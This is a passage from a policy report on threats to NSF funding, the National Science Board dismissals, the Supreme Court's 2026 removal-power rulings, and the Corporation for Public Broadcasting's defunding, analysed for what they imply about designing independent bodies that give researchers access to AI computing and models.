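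That would have protected NAIRR less than it appears, because NAIRR arranges computing time for researchers but doesn't pay their salaries. A research group that loses its NSF grant, and two doctoral students as a result, has little use for free processor hours.

Congress largely ignored Trump's request to cut the NSF's budget for fiscal year 2026. In July 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion for the agency and the Senate committee approved $9 billion, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Congress Moves Forward on FY 2026 NSF Funding Proposals* (2025). The final law, which Trump signed in January 2026, provided $8.75 billion. *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Congress similarly refused cuts to several other science agencies.

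In April 2026 the president again proposed cutting NSF's budget, by 54.7 per cent to $3.96 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Political Science Now's *A Review and Analysis of the FY2027 President's Budget Request*. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, calculates that this would reduce the share of grant applications NSF can fund from 19 per cent to 7 per cent. Widder has spent much of his career arguing for NSF's budget and writes as an advocate, but he is as critical of the agency's supporters as of the White House.

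The House and Senate disagree again over NSF's budget. House appropriators backed a 20 per cent cut, while the draft bill that Senate appropriators released on 12 November would give NSF a modest increase, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026).

| Stage | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year's level | $9.1 billion | $8.75 billion |
| President's request | $3.9 billion | $3.96 billion |
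| House committee | $7 billion | About $7 billion |
| Senate committee | $9 billion | A modest increase |
| Enacted | $8.75 billion, in January 2026 | Undecided in early December 2026 |

Temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026. If Congress agrees on a full-year act by then, the fiscal 2026 result suggests that NSF's budget will be much closer to the Senate's figure than to the House's. Another stopgap at about last year's rate would be better for NSF than the House bill, and a stopgap lasting into January would leave the decision to a new Congress. If Congress passes nothing, NSF's funding lapses and most of its work has to stop.

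### The $1.4 billion that NSF did not commit

NSF had its full appropriation by late January 2026 but was slow to award the money. *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that NSF committed $6.4 billion in research funds in fiscal 2026, down from $8.3 billion. It made 6,218 awards, compared with 8,647 the year before and 10,937 in fiscal 2024. These counts come from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants.

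The $1.4 billion figure comes from a 2 October *New York Times* report that NSF had withheld that much research money in 2026. The final number may differ. Grant Witness's data suggest a total of over $1 billion, while a document that the White House budget office (OMB) approved in August estimated that NSF would carry $1.7 billion into the next year. On any of these figures, the delayed amount was several times the roughly $0.3 billion that Congress had cut.

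An NSF spokesperson told the *Times* that the agency had carried funds over for "agency priorities that are aligned with broader administration initiatives". *Nature* had reported earlier that NSF was holding about $1 billion for the Grand Research Challenges, an initiative of the White House science office. Michael Kratsios, who heads that office, told a House committee in July that he did not know the details of nearly $1 billion in delayed grants, and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

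NSF can still commit its fiscal 2026 research funds until 30 September 2027, because Congress gives it two years to do so. But a laboratory that expected a grant in June 2026 may already have laid off staff. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, quotes Scott Delaney of Grant Witness as saying that the shortfall means "fewer scientists doing less science", even if none of the money expires.

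It is harder to say whether the delay was lawful. The Impoundment Control Act does not let the executive defer spending because it prefers other priorities, and NSF's explanation sounds much like that. The agency could reply that it deferred nothing, since Congress gave it two years and it chose to use the second. That defence is reasonable for a modest carry-over but weaker for one this large, which NSF does not normally have, especially if the purpose was to pay for initiatives that Congress never considered.

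GAO's decisions on the National Weather Service and the Institute of Museum and Library Services tend to support the same conclusion, since NSF's pace of spending fell by nearly a quarter and the money it held back was for grants. But neither decision depended on two-year research money, so they are only rough guides to how GAO or a court would treat NSF.

The two-year spending period also makes it harder for researchers to sue. In September 2026 a judge ordered the Institute of Education Sciences, another research funder, to report on its progress in awarding grants, after several groups questioned its promise to spend everything. An approaching deadline gives a judge a reason to act quickly, but NSF can say until the last weeks of September 2027 that it still plans to spend the money. An applicant who never received a grant may also struggle to prove that NSF owed them one.

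### Money moved inside the agency

NSF also changed which researchers got money. In June 2026 Mervis's *Science* article *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* reported that the agency was trimming hundreds of basic research programmes by 20 to 30 per cent or more, although its total budget had fallen by only 3 per cent. NSF had not publicly explained the cuts, Mervis wrote, but unnamed sources suspected it wanted the money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative it had launched in May to fund independent teams that turn discoveries into products.

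Congress's final spending agreement for fiscal 2026 provided that none of NSF's directorates, the large divisions that run its research programmes, should lose more than 5 per cent compared with fiscal 2024. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that under NSF's current plan each of the six traditional directorates lost more than that. Together they lost $860 million, or 16 per cent, even though the research account received $7,176.5 million in both years. The newer Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which runs X-Labs, grew by $283 million, or 46 per cent. That accounts for a third of what the others lost, and most of the rest went to cross-agency activities, mission support and polar research.

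This matters for AI access because the computing directorate is one of the six. It ran the competition for the NAIRR operations centre, and its staff made the award to NDIF. Nothing suggests that NSF has cut either. Both cost little and suit an administration that wants more AI in science. In July the White House pledged $5 billion for that purpose, partly from NSF's budget. The grants that pay NAIRR's academic users are more exposed, and critical studies of AI systems fit the purpose of that money less clearly.

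Whether the 5 per cent limit is enforceable depends on where Congress put it. The text of an appropriations act binds an agency. Courts will not normally enforce instructions in the explanatory statement that accompanies the act, though agencies usually follow them because they have to face the same committees the next year. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* quotes a critic who places the limit in the bill, while Widder attributes it to the "spending agreement", which could mean the act or the statement.

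Noam Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, thinks such instructions explain much of the difference between agencies. After a slow start, the National Institutes of Health spent its entire budget of around $34 billion for outside research in fiscal 2026. Ross told AIP that this shows how effective congressional restraints in appropriations bills can be. He may be right, but most of NIH's money also expires after one year, which gives its officials a strong reason to spend it quickly in September.

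### Terminated grants

The administration also cancelled grants that NSF had already awarded. The terminations began in April 2025 and mostly affected work that officials considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Government Executive, they also included grants for research on detecting deepfakes and on aspects of AI development.

Records that an advocacy group obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that the White House and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative, helped choose some of the grants that NSF terminated. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes messages from April and May 2025 by Zachary Terrell, who worked at NSF for DOGE. The messages suggest that Terrell recommended ending grants from programmes that Congress had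 required NSF to run, and that he used a list from the office of Florida's governor. On 19 May he wrote that the White House had just sent a list of "misinformation related grants that should be terminated".

Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals NSF funds. After the records came out, a White House spokesperson said he had been speaking only for his own office.

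The records cover one official over two months, so they do not show how many grants outsiders picked. *Congress Approved $8.75 Billion for NSF* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a grant-writing company's blog, estimates the total at 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion. This sum is separate from the $1.4 billion in the *Times* report, which NSF had not yet awarded. If Griffin's figure counts the full value of each grant, the researchers had probably spent part of the money already.

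For independent research on AI, the choice of what to cut is more worrying than the total amount. Studies of deepfakes, chatbots' influence on voters or AI-written propaganda can all be called misinformation research. An official who searches for "misinformation" will find researchers who study some of AI's most immediate harms, and a broker such as NAIRR could come under pressure to stop giving them computing time as well.

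### The loss of staff

Widder's *Hard Times* reports that by September 2026 NSF had lost roughly a third of its workforce since January 2025 and had been without a permanent director for sixteen months. The agency had abolished the 37 divisions within its traditional directorates and taken supervisory jobs away from scientists on loan from universities. The White House had dismissed the whole National Science Board, NSF's governing body, in April.

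NSF programme officers find reviewers, run panels, compare the results and write the recommendation for each award, so an agency with fewer of them will make awards more slowly even if nobody orders a slowdown. Having fewer officers probably explains some of the slowdown in 2026. OMB's August estimate suggests that this was not the main cause, because officials were by then planning for a large carry-over.

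The operations centre gives NAIRR some protection from federal layoffs, because its staff work for universities in California and Texas. However, NSF still supervises the agreement and could end it.

### Promised billions in the CHIPS and Science Act

In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress authorized about $81 billion for NSF over five years, with $20 billion for the new technology directorate and $61 billion for everything else. The Act authorized $17.8 billion for fiscal 2026, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, or 49 per cent of that amount.

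Widder writes that the Act appropriated "almost none" of the $81 billion. This is correct but easy to misread, because the total included NSF's existing work. NSF was already receiving roughly $9 billion a year, which would have come to about $45 billion over the five years. The other $36 billion was new money, and Congress never appropriated it, apart from a brief increase of about $1 billion in fiscal 2023.

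For semiconductor companies, by contrast, the same Act appropriated the subsidies directly, including money for later fiscal years, so the Commerce Department could sign agreements without waiting for another vote. A company that plans to spend billions on a factory needs that assurance. Universities also make long plans, but they are used to applying for money every few years and will start work with less assurance. Congress also has its own reasons to prefer authorizations. They do not add to the deficit in its budget accounts, and they let members announce large increases for science at no immediate cost.

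By Widder's count, Congress has authorized doubling NSF's budget four times in twenty years but has never funded the doubling. The 2002 law authorized an increase from $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion, but NSF received $5.9 billion in the final year. Adjusted for inflation, its budget was almost the same in fiscal 2026 as in fiscal 2006.

An unfunded authorization can harm an agency's other programs. The 2022 Act gave NSF a technology directorate with duties set by law, and NSF had to pay for it out of a budget that hardly grew. If a statute made NAIRR permanent without an appropriation, NSF could similarly have to pay for it with money from related computing grants.

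But the directorate's legal status has given it some protection. The fiscal 2027 request would cut its budget by 43 per cent, while the social sciences directorate, which has no statute of its own, would close. NSF's leaders have already told staff to expect that closure. NAIRR also lacks a statute, and will remain in this weaker position until Congress passes one of the bills that would establish it.

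### What multi-year money would have changed

NSF's research money already lasts two years, so its record gives some idea of what longer funding would do. For example, Congress could have given NAIRR a separate five-year appropriation of $35 million in 2024, enough for the operations centre.

Funding provided in advance would have helped most with late budgets. The fiscal 2026 funding law was enacted almost four months into the fiscal year, and fiscal 2027 has begun with at least ten weeks of temporary funding. With advance funding, NSF could have opened the competition for the centre in 2024 instead of September 2025, and the new operator might have started work before the pilot's planned end in January 2026. The president's two requests would also have mattered less to NAIRR, since an unfavourable request cannot remove money that Congress has already provided. Congress could still have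 cancelled the balance through a rescission.

A longer period of availability would not have made NSF spend the money. With one-year funds, officials who delay risk losing the whole sum on 30 September and having to defend that loss in public. Two-year funds let NSF put off $1.4 billion of research without losing any of it. Five-year funds could let an administration hold money back for an entire presidential term, and researchers would then depend on the next administration to spend it. NSF's carry-over will be exposed to a pocket rescission in August 2027.

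To reduce the problem, Congress could, for example, give NAIRR five years of funding but require NSF to commit at least $7 million of it each year to an operator outside government. A missed deadline would be easy to prove, and GAO or a court would not have to guess at NSF's motives.

Making the money available for longer would not have stopped NSF from transferring it between directorates. If the act only provides money for "research and related activities", NSF can spend it on X-Labs in any year it remains available. A line in the act that gives NAIRR a specific sum would prevent that, even if the money were available for only one year.

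If NSF had committed all $9 million to NDIF in May 2024, the project would not have needed further instalments from a smaller and less friendly agency. But the university draws down the money as it spends it, so an official who ended the award in 2025 could still have withheld most of it. The terms of the award have to protect against termination, for instance by allowing NSF to end it only for misconduct or poor performance.

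A five-year appropriation for research would not have stopped the executive from dismissing the NSF staff who award the grants. NSF pays its employees from a separate account, which the fiscal 2026 request would have cut by 20.8 per cent.

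## Fixed-term boards: the National Science Board dismissals and Trump v. Slaughter

Congress created the National Science Board, NSF's governing board, in 1950 and designed it to outlast the president who appointed it. The Board advises the president and Congress on science policy, approves NSF's major awards and guides the agency's direction. Its members serve six-year terms, but in April 2026 President Trump dismissed all of them in one day. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled that Congress generally cannot prevent such dismissals at agencies that exercise executive power, even by explicitly banning them.

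### How staggered terms work

The board has 25 seats. NSF's director holds one, and the president appoints scientists and engineers from universities and industry to the other 24. Mervis (2026), in *Trump Fires All 24 Members of National Science Foundation’s Governing Body*, notes that presidents choose eight members every two years. If every member serves a full term, a president fills 16 of the 24 appointed seats in four years. Replacing all 24 members takes six years, so only a re-elected president could do it.

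Staggered terms therefore delay a president's control of the board but do not prevent it. The batches come in even-numbered years. If the previous president filled both batches in the last term, a new president starts with 16 members chosen by that predecessor, and the new president's appointees cannot outnumber them until the second batch, about three years later. Vacancies shorten the delay only slightly. In early 2026 the director's seat was empty, and apparently so were two others. Even if Trump had filled those three seats and the eight due that year, he would have chosen 11 of the 25 members, two short of a majority.

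According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the six-year terms are meant to overlap administrations. This helps an agency whose awards often run for five years, because some of the people who approved a project are still there to defend it. The overlap depends on presidents letting members finish their terms.

### The dismissals of April 2026

On Friday 24 April, the White House personnel office emailed every member on Trump's behalf to say that their position was "terminated, effective immediately". CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026) puts the number dismissed at 22. Mervis's headline gives 24, the number of appointed seats. The email gave no reason, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The board had planned to meet in early May and was finishing a report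 on the state of US science.

One of the dismissed members, Keivan Stassun of Vanderbilt University, told Mervis that the White House had already been ignoring the board's authority and dictating policy at NSF. If he is right, the dismissals ended oversight that was already failing.

The board's seats were still empty on 10 September, according to Widder. The post of NSF director had been vacant since Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned in April 2025. E&E News' *Trump eliminates NSF advisory board* reports that Trump had nominated Jim O'Neill, an investor, to replace him. An administration that wants to run NSF directly has little reason to fill the board quickly, because an empty board cannot object to its decisions. NSF announced the award for the NAIRR operations centre in September with no board in place, though at $7 million a year the award may have been too small to need the board's approval.

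Widder partly blames the dismissals on Congress's 2012 decision to stop requiring Senate confirmation for board members. He writes that it "opened a door the White House walked through", and that scientists accepted the change without understanding it. This probably overstates what confirmation would have done, because a president can dismiss a confirmed member without the Senate's consent. Confirmation would have made the dismissals less attractive if Trump had wanted loyal replacements, since the Senate would have had to approve each one, but it would not have deterred a president who was content to leave the seats empty.

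A more important weakness was that the National Science Foundation Act sets the length of a board member's term but does not appear ever to have limited the grounds for dismissal. Congress had already given such for-cause protection to railway regulators in 1887 and to members of the Federal Trade Commission in 1914.

In her dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on the work of some historians to argue that lawyers in the 1790s understood a fixed term to rule out early removal. She cited *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Supreme Court described a justice of the peace with a five-year term as not removable at the president's will. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that a justice of the peace exercises judicial power. He also noted that in 1789 James Madison proposed a Treasury comptroller who would serve a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President".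 Later case law mostly favours Roberts. In 1897, for example, the Court allowed the early removal of a district attorney because it read the statute as leaving the president that power. A fixed term now sets the date when members must leave or be reappointed, but it does not guarantee that they will stay until then.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, a president could dismiss one of its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a protection that the science board lacked. The commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party.

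Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, in 1933 without alleging any of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It reasoned that the commission exercised none of the president's executive power because it mainly assisted Congress and the courts by investigating, reporting and hearing cases. Congress relied on this decision for ninety years as it created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

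In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which considered itself bound by the 1935 decision. The Supreme Court then suspended that ruling while it considered the case, so she stayed out of office.

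The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three. The majority held that the for-cause protection of Federal Trade Commission members violates the Constitution, and it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the commission makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. He reasoned that these are all executive powers, so the people who use them are the president's subordinates and the president may dismiss them at will.

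### The arguments over removal at will

Roberts based the ruling on democratic accountability. The Constitution gives executive power to one elected person, who needs thousands of officials to exercise it. If the president cannot dismiss them, they can use that power against the president's wishes, and voters cannot tell whom to blame. He added that officials independent of the president are still subject to politics, because they often come to depend more on Congress. He also argued that the opposing view has no natural limit, because if Congress may protect trade commissioners from dismissal, it could put the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department beyond the president's control.

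Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution values stability and the impartial administration of the law as well as accountability, and that officials who fear dismissal have a reason to flatter the president instead of doing their jobs. She also thought presidents already had enough control. They could choose the commission's chair, influence its budget and dismiss a commissioner who neglected the work, and the commission's priorities had shifted between administrations. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this balance, she argued, and the Court had no good reason to replace it with its own.

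She also predicted that other safeguards would fail along with for-cause protection. A president can defeat a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party and leaving the seats empty. The FTC had only two commissioners by the time of the ruling, both Republicans according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

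The accountability argument is strong when officials can punish people. A company that has to pay a fine, or a voter who thinks the fine unfair, should be able to hold an elected person responsible for it. The argument is much weaker for research. The public gains little from a test of an AI model if the testers expect to lose their jobs over an unwelcome result, and voters do not need to hold a president responsible for a measurement. Allocating computing time falls in between. A board that hands out a scarce public resource could favour its members' own universities, and someone should be able to stop it, but a president could still dismiss members for that under for-cause protection.

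### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court exempted the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the bank's 111-year history.

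In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook remain in office during her lawsuit. The majority ruled for her because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond, and it left lower courts to determine whether he had sufficient cause to remove her. It also upheld the for-cause protection itself, which the government had not challenged.

Roberts relied on history for that last step. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton had argued that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage the bank's credit. Roberts placed the Federal Reserve in the same tradition of protecting monetary policy from political interference. Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in Slaughter's case, dissented in Cook's, seeing a "serious tension" between the two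 decisions.

An AI body could make an argument like Hamilton's, since foreign governments and rival developers will distrust its test results if they suspect politicians influenced them. But the Court protected the Federal Reserve because of its historical lineage, which many other agencies that would benefit from looking independent don't have. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that judges may look for similar institutions from the founding era when considering other exceptions. No institution of the 1790s resembled an AI testing laboratory or a shared computing service. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) concludes that the exception may cover only the Federal Reserve.

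Congress could not solve this by placing an AI board inside the Federal Reserve, either. According to a passage from the decision in Cook's case, quoted in Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, Congress may not give the central bank regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

The decision could still help some other bodies where for-cause protection remains lawful. A statute that combines this protection with a fixed term should entitle members to notice and a hearing, and a court may be able to keep them in office while they sue. The members of the National Science Board had a fixed term but no for-cause protection, and Trump could dismiss them by email.

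### Two invented access boards

Suppose Congress creates an AI access board whose members serve six-year terms and can be removed only for cause. In one version, the board only allocates time on public computers to researchers. In the other, it can order developers to give researchers access to their models and fine those that refuse.

Protection from removal would almost certainly be void for the board with power over developers. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, as the board clearly would if it issued an order backed by a fine. Losing the protection would also make the board more dangerous, because courts have usually struck out an unconstitutional removal clause and left the rest of the law in force. The board would keep its powers while its members served at the president's pleasure. Neil Gorsuch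 raised this problem in his concurrence when he asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control it. A president could use such a board to demand access to the models of a company he disliked and leave its competitors alone, which is easy to imagine given the White House's hostility to Anthropic in 2026. Congress should therefore give an access board only the powers it would be willing to give the president.

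The board that allocates computing time has a better case. Roberts left open the status of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", and he noted that some offices Congress creates carry no such power. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026) describes this as a sign that courts may treat bodies with limited functions differently. The board's lawyers could argue that it gives no one orders. The government would answer that the board carries out a federal law and distributes public property, as executive departments do when they award grants. The government's argument seems more likely to succeed with the current Court, but no ruling has settled the question.

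#### An advisory board

Congress could make for-cause protection easier to defend by reducing the board's authority. If the board only advised NSF's director on allocations, it would exercise very little executive power. But the director, whom the president can dismiss, could ignore the advice. Congress could make that harder by requiring NSF to publish each recommendation and the director's reasons for departing from it.

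An advisory version of the other board could recommend that a department order a developer to open its models. The department's head would decide, so the president would control whether the developer was compelled. The National Science Board itself might not have qualified as advisory because it also approves major awards, although news reports often describe it that way.

#### A body that serves Congress

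Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". A board in the legislative branch could perhaps allocate computing time for studies that congressional committees need, such as tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. A general service for universities would be harder to justify on this basis.

A lawsuit by Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights at the Library of Congress, may help show how far this protection extends. Trump tried to dismiss her, and the Supreme Court has let her stay in office during the suit without ruling on its merits.

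The board with power over developers could not move to the legislative branch, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give the power to execute a law to an official it can remove. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, however, and a legislative body with technical staff could help them decide what to request from developers.

#### A private nonprofit

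A congressional charter does not by itself give an organisation executive power. Roberts gave the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples of chartered bodies. For allocating computing time, a nonprofit whose trustees elect their own successors is probably the best choice, because the president would have no trustees to dismiss. NSF could fund it through an award like the one for the NAIRR operations centre, though the main danger would then be losing that award. If Congress let the president appoint the trustees, they would again risk dismissal, as happened to board members at the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and the US Institute of Peace.

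A nonprofit is a poor choice for forcing developers to grant access. A law that let a private organisation give orders to companies and fine them would face serious constitutional objections of its own. Without such powers, the nonprofit would have to negotiate with developers, as government testers do now.

#### Members whom the president does not appoint

Under the Constitution, Congress may let department heads or courts appoint "inferior officers", who are supervised by a more senior official. The Congressional Research Service explains that the power to dismiss these officers has traditionally belonged to whoever appoints them, and that the Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict their dismissal. The majority in Trump v. Slaughter did not address those precedents, although its reasoning puts them in doubt.

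If NSF's director appointed the members who allocate computing time, a president who wanted them gone would probably need the director to remove them. For-cause protection would give the director a lawful reason to refuse. The president could then replace the director, but finding a compliant successor would take time and attract attention. The Constitution doesn't allow Congress to avoid this problem by letting, say, a group of universities appoint federal officers, but universities could choose the board of a private nonprofit. PCORI, a nonprofit that funds health research, varies this arrangement by having the head of GAO appoint most of its board.

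This route is less useful for the board with power over developers. If its orders were final, its members would probably count as principal officers, whom the president must nominate and the Senate must confirm. Congress could make them inferior officers by letting a cabinet secretary review their orders, but the secretary could then cancel any order the president disliked.

### Rules for an empty board

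Congress can also plan for dismissals it cannot prevent. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which stop an agency from acting with too few members, and supermajority votes, which can force the president's party to win at least one vote from the other party. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules like these.

A quorum rule would suit the board with power over developers. If a president dismissed most of its members, the few who remained could not issue orders on their own. The same rule could be dangerous for the board that allocates computing time, because a president could stop the research just by dismissing enough members to break the quorum.

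That board needs a rule that keeps the computers available. For example, Congress could provide that after 60 days without a quorum, existing allocations continue and the operator awards new ones under the last published criteria. Morgan Lewis expects litigants to challenge fixed terms, party-balance rules and provisions that let members stay until they are replaced. An allocation rule would be harder to challenge on those grounds because it would not limit whom the president may dismiss.

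## Chartered nonprofits: the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and the US Institute of Peace

Congress can also give a public task to a nonprofit corporation. It creates the corporation by statute, declares it independent of the government and lets the president appoint the board. The corporation can then own property, accept gifts, hire its own staff and lawyers, and sign contracts without going through a department. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which passed federal money to public radio and television stations, was a corporation of this kind for 58 years. The US Institute of Peace, which does research and training on ending wars, has been one since 1984.

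The Trump administration tried to take control of both the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) and the US Institute of Peace in 2025. CPB's board kept its seats, but CPB dissolved after Congress cancelled its future funding. The institute lost its board, staff and headquarters to the executive within about three weeks, although its charter stayed in force and Congress had not voted on the takeover.

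A corporation can be part of the government under the Constitution even if a statute calls it private. Under the test in a footnote to the D.C. Circuit's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. CPB's law said it would "not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government", but the president appointed all nine directors, so it probably met the test. Georgetown University, which also has a congressional charter, does not meet the test because it chooses its own directors.

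### Why Congress funded public broadcasting two years ahead

The Carnegie Commission, whose 1967 report led to CPB's creation, wanted to pay for public television with a tax on new television sets, with the proceeds held in a trust fund. Congress chose ordinary appropriations instead, which left CPB vulnerable to political opposition. In 1972 Richard Nixon, who considered public television hostile to him, vetoed a two-year funding bill. Congress responded in 1975 with a longer authorization, and from then on it usually approved CPB's money two years in advance.

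The full-year funding law that Congress passed in March 2025 for fiscal 2025 included an advance appropriation of $535 million for CPB to use in fiscal 2027. Congress had provided the same amount for fiscal 2026 a year earlier. A committee angry about a documentary in 2025 therefore could not use the ordinary budget round to cut the broadcasters' funding before fiscal 2028. The advance funding also let stations plan series that take years to make and tell private donors how much federal money to expect.

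Advance funding protected CPB fairly well for decades. CPB did not have to worry about late budgets, and Congress kept funding it even though Trump proposed ending its funding in every budget of his first term. But in 1981 and 1995 Congress cut advance money it had already provided, so it was clear that the money could be taken back.

### The attempt to remove CPB's directors

On 28 April 2025 the White House emailed three of CPB's five sitting directors to say that their positions were terminated. CPB sued the next day, arguing that the president had no power to dismiss the directors of a private corporation. It could not argue that Trump lacked a permitted reason, because its statute set six-year terms but did not require cause for removal.

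Judge Randolph Moss refused to issue a preliminary injunction in June, finding that the directors had not shown they were likely to win or would suffer irreparable harm. But his decision did not remove them. The board had changed its bylaws to require the votes of two-thirds of the other directors to dismiss one, and the three continued to serve. In July the Justice Department sued to remove them.

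CPB could hold out because it controlled its own offices, payroll and bank accounts, so the administration needed a court order to enforce the dismissals. But CPB still came under pressure. On 1 May Trump had ordered it to stop funding NPR, the national radio network, and PBS, its television counterpart. CPB replied that it did not take orders from the president. NPR later alleged in court that CPB had backed out of a $36 million satellite deal to please the White House. CPB denied this, and the two settled in November.

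### The Rescissions Act of 2025

By then Trump had turned to an easier method, asking Congress on 3 June 2025 to cancel $9.4 billion, most of it foreign aid. The request included all of CPB's money for fiscal 2026 and 2027, just under $1.1 billion.

Republicans held only 53 seats in the Senate, but a rescission bill needs just a simple majority there if Congress finishes within 45 days.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote |
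|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The House passes the bill | 214–212 |
| 15 July | The Senate votes to take it up | 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie |
| 17 July | The Senate passes an amended bill | 51–48 |
| 18 July | The House accepts the Senate's version | 216–213 |
| 24 July | Trump signs it | |

If one representative had switched sides in June, the vote would have been a tie and the bill would have failed. The last House vote came on the final day of the 45-day period. Senators removed a $400 million cut to AIDS programmes, which shows that a popular programme could still be spared, but no majority formed to do the same for public broadcasting.

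Advance appropriation gave CPB almost no protection against this procedure, and in one respect made its position worse. Because Congress had already provided money for two further years, a bare Republican majority could cancel both at once. With annual funding, CPB would have had little or nothing left to cancel in July 2025, and its fiscal 2026 money would have been decided in a large spending bill that needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Republicans could still have refused to include CPB in that bill, but Democrats could have used their votes to bargain for it.

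Trump signed the cancellation of the fiscal 2027 money only four months after signing the law that provided it. An advance appropriation gives little protection when one party controls the White House and both chambers of Congress and is willing to vote for a cut.

### The case for ending the funding

For decades, conservatives had wanted to end federal support for public media (TV Technology, *Board Votes to Dissolve Corporation for Public Broadcasting*). CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026) traces the 2025 effort to Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a new administration.

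The White House's first main argument was that NPR and PBS were politically biased, so conservative taxpayers were paying for news that treated them unfairly. Critics could cite a 2024 essay in which Uri Berliner, then a senior editor at NPR, argued that its newsroom had lost its range of political views. The White House's second main argument was that the subsidy had become unnecessary. In 1967 most households had a handful of channels, whereas Americans now have more news and entertainment than they can use, much of it free. A related argument, which doesn't depend on bias, is that journalists who rely on public money may seem less independent of the politicians who provide it.

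CPB's defenders mostly talked about local services. *Senator Markey Statement on Dissolution of Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, January 2026) listed trusted news, children's programmes, local storytelling and emergency information among what CPB had supported. In Alaska, for example, public stations relay tsunami warnings to places with few other broadcasters. Lisa Murkowski, one of the state's Republican senators, voted against the bill.

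The argument from abundance is fairly strong for national news but weak for a remote town with one station. The cut also missed its main target, because NPR received only about 1 per cent of its budget directly from the federal government and PBS about 15 per cent. Some rural stations depended on CPB for a large part of their budgets. According to *Corporation for Public Broadcasting, gutted of federal funds, votes to dissolve* (Nover, 2026), CPB distributed money to more than 1,500 local stations. Most of them had little to do with the programmes that critics disliked.

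An AI broker would have the same problem. If three of the 800 projects it gave computing time to embarrassed a governing party, the party could not easily stop only those three, but it could stop all 800 by cutting the broker's appropriation.

### CPB's decision to dissolve

CPB still had its fiscal 2025 money when Trump signed the law, 68 days before the fiscal year ended. In August it announced that it would wind down, and that autumn it laid off most of its staff. On 5 January 2026 it announced that its directors had voted to dissolve it. The Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026) dates the unanimous vote to 10 December, but the Associated Press reported that it took place on the day of the announcement.

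CPB's directors could have kept it going as a shell in case a later Congress restored its funding, according to an AP story published by MPR News, *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026). Radio Ink's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Officially Votes to Disband* reports that they decided an empty corporation would be open to political misuse and legal risk. They arranged to distribute the remaining money as Congress had intended and to preserve the archives with the University of Maryland and another partner.

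The fear of misuse was reasonable, because the president could have filled vacant seats or won the case against the three directors, and a new board could then have used CPB's name and remaining money for something else. Dissolving CPB prevented that, but a future Congress that wants to fund public broadcasting again will have to set up a new intermediary as well as find the money.

### The institute's charter

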